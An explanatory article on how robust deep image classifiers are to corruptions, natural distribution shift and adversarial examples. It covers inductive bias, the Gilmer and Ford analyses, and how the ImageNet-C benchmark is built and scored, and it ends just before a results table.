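# Robustness of deep vision models to image corruptions and natural distribution shift, and the role of inductive bias

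## What robustness, distribution shift and inductive bias mean

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, as a grid of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Nearly all current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. Robustness is, loosely, how well a classifier's accuracy holds up when the test pictures differ from the training pictures. Sometimes an attacker causes the difference by altering pixels to force a mistake. Non-adversarial robustness concerns differences that arise without an attacker, such as fog, a shaking camera, heavy file compression, or a country where the buses look different from those in the training pictures.

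### Classifiers and ImageNet

Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that made a subset of it the standard test. Since 2012 that subset has had 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, each with one correct label. The organisers found the photographs through Flickr and other search engines and paid crowd workers to check them. They gathered the test images by the same procedure as the training images, so a good score shows that a model can handle new photographs similar to those it was trained on.

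*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) defines the two usual measures of classification error. Top-1 error is the share of images the classifier labels wrongly. Top-5 error is the share whose correct label is not among its five best guesses. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, while a trained human's is about 5%. Top-1 error is a stricter measure, and ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, has a top-1 error of 23.9%.

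ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, the dominant design of the 2010s. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the kernel by the kernel's weights and adds up the products. The sums form a map of where a small pattern, such as an edge, occurs. Later layers do the same to those maps, so edges combine into parts and parts into objects.

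*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the main alternative, the vision transformer. It cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a learned code for the patch's position. Layers of self-attention then update the description of each patch with a weighted mix of all the patches, where the weights depend on what the patches contain. Opposite corners of a picture can therefore influence each other in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to connect them.

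### Familiar and unfamiliar images

Statisticians treat the training images and their labels as draws from a probability distribution. Test images from the same distribution are in-distribution (ID), and images from any other are out-of-distribution (OOD). Both terms are relative to a particular training set, so a pencil sketch of a cat is OOD for a model trained only on photographs but ID for one trained on sketches.

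A distribution shift is a difference between the training and test distributions. In a covariate shift the images change while the labelling rule does not. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) has the example of a model that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then meets cartoons of them. In symbols, following *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), with *s* for the source of the training data and *t* for the target:

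$$p_s(x) \neq p_t(x), \qquad p_s(y\mid x) = p_t(y\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the image and *y* the label. Artificial corruptions roughly fit this definition, since adding noise to a photograph of a dog doesn't change the label "dog". Extreme corruptions fit less well. If fog hides the dog completely, the pixels no longer determine the label, so *p(y | x)* has changed too.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that generalisation is impossible when the test distribution bears no resemblance to the training distribution, so any claim of robustness needs a statement of the shifts it covers. The term "out-of-distribution" has a different meaning in the neighbouring field of OOD detection, where, as *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains, it mostly refers to images of classes that were absent from training, which the model should reject.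 In robustness research, the model is usually expected to give the right label to an altered or unusual image of a class it was trained on.

### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set two measures next to each other. Let *f* be the classifier, *D* the distribution of images and labels, and *C* a set of corruptions, each with a probability that approximates its real-world frequency. Corruption robustness is

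$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

and adversarial robustness is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\;\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

The first is the accuracy on corrupted test images, averaged over the corruptions in *C*, which are chosen independently of the classifier. The second is the accuracy under the most damaging pattern *δ* of all those smaller than a budget *b*. The subscript *p* determines how size is measured; with *p* = ∞, the size of *δ* is the largest change to any single pixel value.

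Hendrycks and Dietterich's formula for adversarial robustness has the minimum outside the probability, so the same perturbation *δ* applies to every image. In practice, attacks usually choose a separate *δ* for each image. Adversarial robustness in that stronger sense is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted *δ*.

A toy example shows how far the two measures can diverge. A classifier sorts grey images of 100 by 100 pixels into "light" and "dark", with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Half the images are light, with every pixel at 0.51, and half are dark, with every pixel at 0.49. The classifier averages the 10,000 pixels and answers "light" if the average is above 0.5.

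Adding independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each pixel would swamp the picture for a human viewer. But the noise largely cancels when the classifier averages 10,000 pixels, leaving a standard deviation of only 0.2/√10,000 = 0.002. The true average is 0.01 from the boundary, which is five standard deviations, so the classifier errs about three times in ten million. Blurring the clean picture has no effect because every pixel already equals its neighbours. The classifier's robustness over these two corruptions is therefore practically 100%.

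An attacker with a budget of 0.012 per pixel needs far less. Lowering every pixel of a light picture by 0.011 brings the average to 0.499, and the answer flips; raising every pixel of a dark picture does the same in reverse. Accuracy drops to zero, with changes about one eighteenth the size of the noise, because all of them push in the same direction. (If a single *δ* had to serve for all the pictures, it could defeat only the light ones or only the dark ones, and the formula as printed would give 50%.)

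Like any corruption score, the 100% also depends on which corruptions *C* contains. Suppose a third corruption brightens every picture by 0.05. The classifier then labels all the dark pictures "light", so accuracy under that corruption is 50%, and the equally weighted average over the three corruptions falls to 83%. A good adversarial score doesn't guarantee a good corruption score, because many ordinary corruptions, such as salt-and-pepper noise, change pixels by much more than the usual adversarial budgets allow.

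### Where corruptions end and shifts begin

The formulas start from a given list of corruptions and do not specify how a corruption differs from a distribution shift. In *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) found hardly any formal definitions of non-adversarial robustness in the literature and proposed a framework based on how an image is produced.

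Drenkow and colleagues describe how an image and its label arise with a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of the variables before it plus a random term. The task first separates the concepts of interest from the environment. For a driverless car that reads street signs, the concepts are the classes of sign, and the environment includes weather, lighting and anything else that interferes with reading the signs. A sensor, here the camera, records the scene and adds noise, blur or lens distortion. A rendering step may then compress the file or restyle the picture. The resulting image and the task together determine the label. The model implies a probability for every kind of weather, camera fault and degree of compression.

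On this view, a corruption is a rare draw from an unchanged process, in which the environment, the sensor or the rendering takes a value from the tail of its distribution. A distribution shift is a change in the process itself that gives one or more variables a new distribution. Evaluators test robustness to corruptions by making what causal theorists call a soft intervention. For the test only, they draw the weather from a distribution that favours rare values and leave the mix of signs unchanged.

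Drenkow and colleagues illustrate the difference between distribution shift and corruption with the street signs. If the assumed process covers one geographical location, collecting images in another country is a distribution shift, because the landscape, languages and signs change. (If a familiar symbol means something else there, the labelling rule also changes, so the shift is more than a covariate shift.) A rare snowfall in the original location is a corruption.

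A made-up example shows why this matters for measurement. Suppose the classifier reads 95% of signs correctly in clear weather and 20% in snow, and one picture in a thousand has snow in it. Ordinary test accuracy is then 94.9%, which hides the weakness. Under a soft intervention that puts snow in every test picture, accuracy falls to 20%. If the manufacturer later sells the car in a place where three pictures in ten are snowy, accuracy there is 72.5%, and in this case the process that produces the pictures has changed. The snowy pictures could be identical in all three calculations.

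So whether an image counts as corrupted depends on more than the image itself. Drenkow and colleagues accept this, saying that a test set of snowy images is a distribution shift if the assumed process gives such images a probability of zero. In *Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision*, Gojić, Vincan and colleagues (2023) use almost the same example, a sign under heavy snow and a model from a region where snow is rare, and simply call it a distribution shift. They compare the test images with the distribution that the training sample represents, while Drenkow and colleagues compare them with an assumed process behind the sample, which may include weather missing from the sample.

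The causal account is more careful but harder to apply. The paper that presents it acknowledges that the true distributions cannot be known in most situations, and reports that studies often left the real likelihood of their corruptions unknown or unexamined. Comparing training images with test images is easier. By that standard, ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark of artificially degraded ImageNet photographs, also involves a distribution shift, though a synthetic one. A natural distribution shift comes from collecting unmodified images in another way, place, time or style.

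### Inductive bias and its sources

Two classifiers can fit the same training photographs equally well and still disagree about a snowy one. The training images alone cannot show which is right, so something else must have led training to one solution rather than the other. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) defines an inductive bias as whatever lets a learning algorithm prioritise one solution over another "independent of the observed data", a definition that goes back to Tom Mitchell in 1980. For example, a method that fits a straight line to scattered points considers only lines, even though countless curves would pass closer to the points. Whether such a bias helps or hurts depends on whether it suits the problem.

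Architecture is the most familiar source of inductive bias. A convolutional kernel covers only neighbouring pixels (locality), and the network reuses it at every position, so a pattern that moves across the picture produces the same response in a new place. These constraints suit photographs, where nearby pixels tend to be related and an object can appear anywhere. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) adds a third constraint, the spatial hierarchy from fine detail to coarse, and notes that the vision transformer drops the hierarchy and weakens the other two. The paper also fed a transformer individual pixels instead of patches, which removes locality altogether. This transformer outperformed baselines with the locality bias, so even a constraint that seems natural for images may be unnecessary.

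Another source of inductive bias is the training procedure, which includes an objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise, and an optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights step by step. An objective that penalises large weights favours solutions with small ones. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that a neural network's objective has many minima and that different optimisers can end up in different ones. In one of their tests, small networks learned three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset one after the other. Networks trained with the optimiser Shampoo developed a more compact internal representation than networks trained from the same starting weights with two common alternatives, and they forgot less of the earlier tasks. Pascanu and colleagues describe such examples as closer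 to thought experiments than to a method. The tests concern forgetting, so they don't show whether a different optimiser would help a classifier in fog.

Data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the training images, also counts as an inductive bias. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) explains that this is because whoever designs the alterations must already know which changes are allowed. For example, mirroring is fine for a photo of a cat but not for a letter "b", which would become a "d". The altered images pass the designer's knowledge on to the model.

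### Why training data is a separate factor

By the definition above, the training images are not an inductive bias, since the bias is what remains once the data are fixed. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, however, count the choice of data as an inductive bias, along with augmentation and architecture. Their findings are still a good argument for treating data separately. They measured invariance, the degree to which a model's response stays the same when an object moves or changes size, and found it similar in ResNets and vision transformers despite their very different architectures. The invariance came mainly from the training data, and augmentation only increased it.

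New architectures often arrive with bigger datasets, so gains from the data can be mistaken for gains from the architecture. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone, without strong regularisation, their vision transformers scored a few percentage points below ResNets of comparable size. With 14 million training images, the transformers came within a few points of the best convolutional networks, and with about 300 million, the largest transformers matched or beat them. After pretraining on Google's in-house set of 303 million images, a smaller transformer reached 87.76% on ImageNet and a large ResNet reached 87.54%. The same transformer reached 85.30% when pretrained on only 14 million images. Changing the data therefore changed accuracy by about 2.5 points, while changing the architecture changed it by about 0.2, although the transformer and the ResNet also differed in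 size and training compute. These accuracies are for familiar photographs, but comparisons under distribution shift can confuse the effects of data and architecture in the same way.

Distribution shift adds a further complication because ID and OOD are relative to the training set. Replacing a convolutional network with a transformer trained on the same images leaves a test set of snowy street signs as unfamiliar as before. Adding ten thousand snowy signs to the training set will probably raise accuracy on snow, but snow is then no longer out-of-distribution, and the higher accuracy may be little evidence of how the model would handle other conditions it has not seen. Augmentation with artificial snow falls between these cases because it is an inductive bias by the definition above but also makes the test set more familiar.

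## Why adversarial examples were studied first, and how they relate to random noise

The toy classifier of light and dark pictures withstood heavy random noise but failed completely under a much smaller change that shifted every pixel in the same direction. In 2013 researchers reported a similar weakness in real networks. For several years, researchers studied this weakness far more than noise, blur or fog, which are much more common in practice.

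### The order of events

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a change too slight for most people to notice can make a network mislabel a picture. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reproduces a well-known case, in which the network AlexNet labels a photograph of a dog "ostrich". Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. To find them, Szegedy and colleagues posed an optimisation problem, which *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) writes as

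$$\min_{\rho}\;\|\rho\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(I+\rho)=\ell,\qquad I+\rho\in[0,1]^m$$

Here *I* is the clean picture with its *m* pixel values, *ρ* the change, *C* the classifier and *ℓ* the wrong label the attacker wants. The size of the change, ‖*ρ*‖₂, is its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The last condition keeps the pixel values between black and white. The solution is the smallest change that makes the classifier label the dog an ostrich. Finding it exactly is too hard when *C* is a deep network, so Szegedy and colleagues used an approximate search.

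*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that random sampling near a correctly labelled picture was an inefficient way to find adversarial examples, so the errors seemed to be rare blind spots that only a directed search would find. A change that fooled one network could also fool another trained on different pictures, so the blind spots were not specific to one training run.

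Work on ordinary image degradation began at about the same time but was scattered. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) tested four leading networks on blur, noise, reduced contrast and two kinds of compression, and found blur and noise the most harmful. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe several more studies from these years. Vasiljevic and colleagues (2016) trained networks further on blurred pictures and found that training on one type of blur was not enough for them to handle others. Hosseini and colleagues (2017) made Google's commercial image-recognition service fail by adding impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. Dodge and Karam found in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) that people outperformed networks on noisy and blurred pictures even after the networks had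 trained on those distortions.

The obvious remedy, training on distorted images, also had a known weakness by then. *Enhancing the Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks on Quality Degraded Datasets* (2017) notes that one earlier approach still needed every expected type of distortion at training time.

These studies had no common test. Each chose its own distortions and strengths, which made it hard to compare remedies. Hendrycks and Dietterich circulated a first version of their benchmark in July 2018 and published the final one in 2019. They wanted a fixed set of corruptions partly to stop researchers from changing the criteria for success or selecting their best results.

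So it is only partly true that corruptions came second. The shared benchmark came five years after Szegedy and colleagues' paper, but the first experiments did not. The oldest study in the review by Drenkow and colleagues dates from 2013, the same year as the dog and the ostrich. (Research on attacks against machine learning in general is older than either and goes back to at least 2004.)

### How lopsided the literature was

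The closest thing to a full count of robustness research comes from Drenkow and colleagues, who searched Compendex, an engineering literature database, for work from January 2012 to July 2021. They kept 53 studies that tested non-adversarial robustness or tried to improve it. Nearly half of the studies they excluded were about adversarial robustness alone, although none of their search terms mentioned attacks. The word "robustness" had come to mean resistance to attack, a usage Hendrycks and Dietterich had already complained about.

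The census misses some of the early work on corruptions. It doesn't cite Dodge and Karam's 2016 study or those of Vasiljevic and Hosseini, perhaps because the search term was "robust" and the review excluded papers without peer review. It presumably missed unreviewed papers on attacks too, so the direction of the imbalance is more reliable than its exact size.

Drenkow and colleagues contradict themselves on how serious the neglected problem of corruption is. In their abstract, they describe the loss of accuracy under corruption as similar to the loss under attack, but in their results section they call it less severe for most categories of corruption. They still find it worrying because in 11 studies, accuracy under noise fell by more than 20% even with a method meant to prevent this.

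*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019) tested the same ordinary network against common perturbations and adversarial attacks. The network kept 85% of its accuracy on average under ten common perturbations, such as noise, blur and rotation, but only 0% to 7% under four attacks that used full knowledge of its weights. The size of this gap depends on the test settings, and stronger blur or a smaller attack budget would narrow it.

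### Why attacks drew more attention

Adversarial examples were probably studied first partly because they surprised researchers. Szegedy and colleagues called networks' vulnerability to them counter-intuitive. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) recall in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that small adversarial changes surprised many researchers, while errors on noisy pictures seemed less surprising and received considerably less attention. A noisy photograph looks worse than a clean one, so it is easy to accept that a model does worse on it, but an adversarial example looks unchanged. This explanation relies on recollections from people in the field rather than a measurement of what motivated them, though Ford, Gilmer and colleagues themselves thought the surprise was misplaced.

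Adversarial robustness also had an exact definition. Once researchers agree on how to measure the size of a change and on a limit to that size, they are all working on the same problem. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy worked with changes of bounded size. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Goodfellow, the three meant this as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues count well over fifty papers on defences that follow nearly the same rules, and they take this as a sign of how much quantifiable rules encourage further research.

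Measuring adversarial robustness exactly requires finding the worst permitted change to each picture. This problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves it efficiently for large networks. Researchers therefore run an attack and count how often it succeeds, but a weak defence can appear strong if the attack is weak. Gilmer and colleagues cite three re-examinations that together found 18 published defences less robust than first reported.

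For corruption robustness, by contrast, the hard part is deciding which corruptions to test and how strong to make them. Running a classifier on foggy pictures and counting its errors is easy. There was no widely accepted set of corruptions and strengths until 2018. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a clear set of rules attracts researchers. If so, the lack of one may explain much of the delay in studying corruptions.

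Another plausible reason is the kind of images vision researchers were used to. Dodge and Karam observed that machine vision systems are usually trained and tested on high-quality images, so a researcher could work on ImageNet for years without a reason to think about fog. In contrast, Hendrycks and Dietterich note that speech researchers prioritize street noise, background chatter and wind over adversarial audio, because common noise is always present and still unsolved. Speech researchers had a shared dataset of noisy speech by 2000, long before anyone made adversarial examples for deep networks. This suggests that vision researchers could have studied common corruptions first.

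Security was another reason to study adversarial examples. Many papers on defences presented small adversarial changes as a danger to deployed systems, most often using the example of driverless cars and altered stop signs. This understandably attracted attention, but that does not show that security was a good reason to study small changes in particular.

### Whether the threat was realistic

Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers would face the constraints that defence papers assumed. In those papers, an attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may alter it only slightly. Real attackers usually have other constraints. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must get past an automatic copyright filter, but viewers will tolerate cropping and odd borders as long as they can follow the fight. A spammer composes an image from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can show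 its face-recognition camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need a change that people cannot detect, but found no compelling example.

The stop sign example is also unconvincing. An attacker who wants a driverless car to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Wind also knocks signs over, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway.

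An attacker can also fool a classifier without altering any pictures, by submitting natural ones until it gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it, because every one made some errors on ordinary test pictures. Several defences also raised that error rate, which made the system easier to fool in this way than an undefended one.

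Gilmer and colleagues also showed that defending against changes within a small budget gives little protection against changes outside it. The best defence of the time for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, had withstood many attempts to break it within the usual budget. They drew a single line in a random direction across a digit, which a person could still read easily, and needed a median of only six tries to cause an error, without knowing the network's weights.

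Goodfellow recorded one disagreement with his co-authors in the paper. He argued that security also depends on whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them and use them against many models, and that the number of errors often matters little. Adversarial examples meet all three conditions. He therefore wanted researchers to weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often attackers are likely to appear. In one comparison, the defence Adversarial Logit Pairing justified its loss of ordinary accuracy only if attackers who followed the assumed rules were present at least 7.1% of the time. The true threshold would be higher because other researchers later broke that defence.

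Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are good scientific reasons to study small adversarial changes, but they object to the security argument for doing so. If their objection is right, a classifier's behaviour on noisy, rotated or partly covered pictures deserved at least as much attention, even from people who cared only about attackers.

### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

Ford and colleagues went further and argued that the two research programmes were studying largely the same errors. They start with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The earlier classifier of light and dark pictures is linear.

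A picture with *n* pixel values can be treated as a point in a space of *n* dimensions. A linear classifier divides that space with a flat boundary, and all the misclassified versions of a given picture lie on the far side. The smallest adversarial change moves the picture straight towards the boundary, so its length is the distance *d* from the clean picture to the boundary.

Now add Gaussian noise, an independent random amount with standard deviation *σ*, to every pixel value. Most of the noise moves the picture parallel to the boundary and cannot affect the answer. Only the component that points straight at the boundary matters, and that component is itself a Gaussian random number with standard deviation *σ*, whatever the number of dimensions. The classifier errs when the component exceeds *d*. If *μ* is the share of noisy copies it gets wrong, and Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard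 Gaussian number is below *t*, then

$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The minus sign makes *d* positive, since Φ⁻¹(*μ*) is negative when the error rate *μ* is below one half. For a linear classifier, the error rate in noise therefore exactly determines the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Ford and colleagues work through a case with *σ* = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the original image. Noise that changes *n* values independently has a typical length of *σ*√*n*, because the squared changes average about *σ*² each and the length is the square root of their sum. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs, have 32 by 32 pixels and three colours, which makes 3,072 values, so the typical length is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54.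 The classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies correctly, yet the nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error. The gap is therefore due to the number of dimensions and doesn't imply anything unusual about the classifier.

The light-and-dark classifier fits the same formula. An image reaches its boundary when each of the 10,000 pixels changes by 0.01, which is a Euclidean distance of 1. With *σ* = 0.2, that distance is five standard deviations, and Φ(−5) gives the error rate of three in ten million found earlier. A typical noisy copy is at a distance of 20 from the original image.

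Progress on noise gives little protection from attack because the boundary moves away much more slowly than the error rate falls. To go from an error rate of 1% to three in ten million, a classifier must eliminate all but one in every 35,000 of its errors, but this only moves the boundary from 2.33 standard deviations away to 5, little more than double the distance.

### How closely real networks follow the formula

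The boundary of a deep network is not flat, so whether the formula applies has to be tested. For each test picture, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong. They then estimated the distance to the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the network's loss. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some with ordinary training, some trained on noisy pictures and one on adversarial examples.

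Most images fell close to the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors somewhat further away than expected. So for these networks, adversarial examples are about as close as one would expect from their errors in noise if the boundary were flat.

Individual pictures can depart from the rule. In one ImageNet example, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda "miniature poodle" at *σ* = 0.08. If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.189, reasonably close to the predicted distance, but an attack that accepted any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, producing the label "indri", a kind of lemur. Ford and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, so their results do not show whether vision transformers follow the rule equally well.

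A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality allows a related conclusion without any assumption about the shape of the boundary. Let *E* be the set of all pictures that the classifier gets wrong, *μ* the probability that a noisy copy falls in *E*, and *ε*\* the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest point of *E*. If *μ* is below one half, then

$$\varepsilon^{*}\;\le\;-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

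with equality when *E* is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The right-hand side is the same expression as before. With *σ* = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, at least half of the noisy copies must be within 0.23 of an error, for any classifier that anyone could build. A flat boundary is the best case, because any other arrangement of the same quantity of errors puts them within easier reach of a typical noisy copy. To raise the median distance to 0.5, a designer would have to cut the error rate in noise to three in ten million or less.

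Ford and colleagues measured these distances for five networks and found them already close to the limit. Improving robustness around noisy pictures therefore mostly requires reducing errors on those pictures. This is difficult even when networks are trained on noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of *σ* = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training pictures but only 77.5% on noisy test pictures.

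However, the theorem applies to the surroundings of noisy pictures, while most research on attacks starts from clean ones. A classifier could in principle be right about everything within a distance of 3 from a clean CIFAR-10 picture and wrong about everything beyond. Noise with *σ* = 0.1 puts nearly every copy about 5.5 from the original, so the classifier would get practically all of them wrong, even though the clean picture has no adversarial example within 3. For clean pictures, the link between errors on noisy copies and adversarial examples therefore depends on the decision boundaries being roughly flat, as Ford and colleagues usually found them to be.

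They found one exception, an adversarially trained MNIST network that had become more robust to small changes without performing better on noisy images. They attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

The MNIST exception limits a test that Ford and colleagues recommend, which is to check whether a defence also helps on pictures with Gaussian noise. Several published defences, including file compression and random resizing of the picture, had appeared to work only because they deprived the attack of a useful gradient, the signal it follows towards an error. The errors themselves remained. Ford and colleagues found that these defences brought no improvement on noisy pictures, so this quick check would have flagged them as suspect. But the MNIST network would also fail the check, although other researchers had confirmed its robustness to small changes. Failure is therefore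 a reason to doubt a defence, but does not prove that it is useless.

### Where the two kinds of robustness come apart

The formula gives no reason to expect the same link for corruptions other than Gaussian noise, such as fog or a change of colour. To test a wider range, Laugros and colleagues sorted part of ImageNet into five broad classes (birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish). They trained one ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, in the ordinary way, one on all ten common perturbations, and four on different kinds of adversarial example. Each score is the accuracy under a perturbation divided by the accuracy on clean pictures, so 1 means no loss of accuracy.

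Training on the common perturbations raised the network's average score on them from 0.85 to 0.97 but barely helped against attacks. Attacks computed with full access to the network's weights kept its scores between 0.01 and 0.08, about the same as the ordinary network's. The adversarially trained networks scored much higher under attack, between 0.27 and 0.89, but averaged 0.84 or 0.85 on common perturbations, no better than the ordinary network. Laugros and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

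"Independent" is too strong for what they found. The averages were equal because opposite changes cancelled out. Adversarial training raised the scores for noise and blur but lowered those for contrast, brightness, colour and translation. The score for Gaussian noise rose from 0.81 to between 0.91 and 0.96, as Ford and colleagues would predict. A set of ten perturbations with more kinds of noise and fewer changes of colour would have produced a higher average and perhaps the opposite conclusion.

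The other half of the result seems harder to reconcile with Ford and colleagues' findings, because the network trained on common perturbations became much more robust to noise but no more robust to attacks. The size of the attacks may explain this. The weakest ones changed each pixel value by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the pictures had the usual 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, such a change has a Euclidean length of about 1.9, ten times the distance at which the attack changed the panda picture's label to poodle. Even if noise training moved the boundary several times further away, these attacks would still cross it. Ford and colleagues found that training on noise improved adversarial robustness only moderately. Both results are compatible with a link between robustness to noise and robustness to attacks that is too weak to protect a network from attacks of the usual size.

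Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence helped more with ordinary image changes than with the attacks it was designed to stop. Adversarial Logit Pairing trains a network to give similar outputs for a clean picture and its adversarial copy. After other researchers had shown that attacks could still defeat it, Hendrycks and Dietterich tested it on a small-image version of ImageNet-P, their companion to ImageNet-C. ImageNet-P turns each photograph into a sequence of slightly different frames, for example by sliding it sideways one pixel at a time, and measures how often the network's prediction changes. A ResNet-50 trained further with the defence changed its top prediction 41% less often, and its top five predictions were 40% more stable by a related measure.

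These figures measure stability, not accuracy. A network that gave every frame the same wrong label would score perfectly, so the result does not show that the defence would help a classifier recognise a dog in fog. It does show that a defence that fails against attackers can still make a network's predictions steadier under noise, blur and small movements. An improvement on ordinary perturbations therefore does not prove that a network is safe from attack.

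## How image-corruption benchmarks are built and scored

Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C benchmark set the pattern for measuring corruption robustness. Most later benchmarks are either copies of its design or attempts to correct it.

### How ImageNet-C degrades a photograph

A program corrupts ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs in 15 ways: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four of weather and four digital effects, such as pixelation. Each type of corruption has five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every photograph and 3.75 million images in all.

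The simplest corruption is Gaussian noise, which resembles the noise from a camera sensor in poor light. To simulate frost, the program lays a randomly chosen, partly transparent picture of frost over the photograph (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*).

Fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm, which computer graphics programmers use to generate random clouds and landscapes. The algorithm gives the four corners of a square random values and sets the centre to their average plus a random amount. It fills in the midpoints of the sides in the same way, then repeats the process on smaller and smaller squares, reducing the random amounts each time. The program generates a new cloudy texture this way for each photograph and mixes it into the image.

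A corruption's name is only a rough guide to its effect. Frosted glass blur, for instance, shuffles pixels at random. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found that it behaved more like noise than blur in their tests (*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*).

Networks should not train on ImageNet-C's images or corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how they handle unfamiliar degradation. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that people cope easily with a new Instagram filter. Networks may train with other distortions, as well as cropping and mirroring. The benchmark provides four extra corruptions for tuning a model before the test: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

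The rule has gaps. Mintun and colleagues consider the four extra corruptions too similar to the main 15 to show whether a model can handle corruptions of a different kind. The rule also allows researchers to train on corruptions similar to those in the test, and Mintun and colleagues found that augmentations help most with corruptions they resemble. Web-scale training sets also already contain many blurred and compressed pictures, a problem that the later benchmark LAION-C addresses.

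### From error rates to a single score

Let $E^{f}_{s,c}$ be the top-1 error of classifier *f* under corruption *c* at severity *s*. The corruption error (CE) adds up the errors at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}^{f}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}$$

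To compute mean corruption error (mCE), researchers divide a model's error on each type of corruption by AlexNet's error on the same type, then average the ratios. The division makes easy and hard corruptions more comparable. Researchers usually multiply the average by 100, so AlexNet's mCE is 100 by definition. A lower mCE is better.

The relative corruption error first subtracts each network's error on clean pictures, so it compares how much accuracy the two networks lose:

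$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{f}_{s,c}-E^{f}_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}$$

Its average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich published these values for ResNet-50, along with AlexNet's average error over the five severities:

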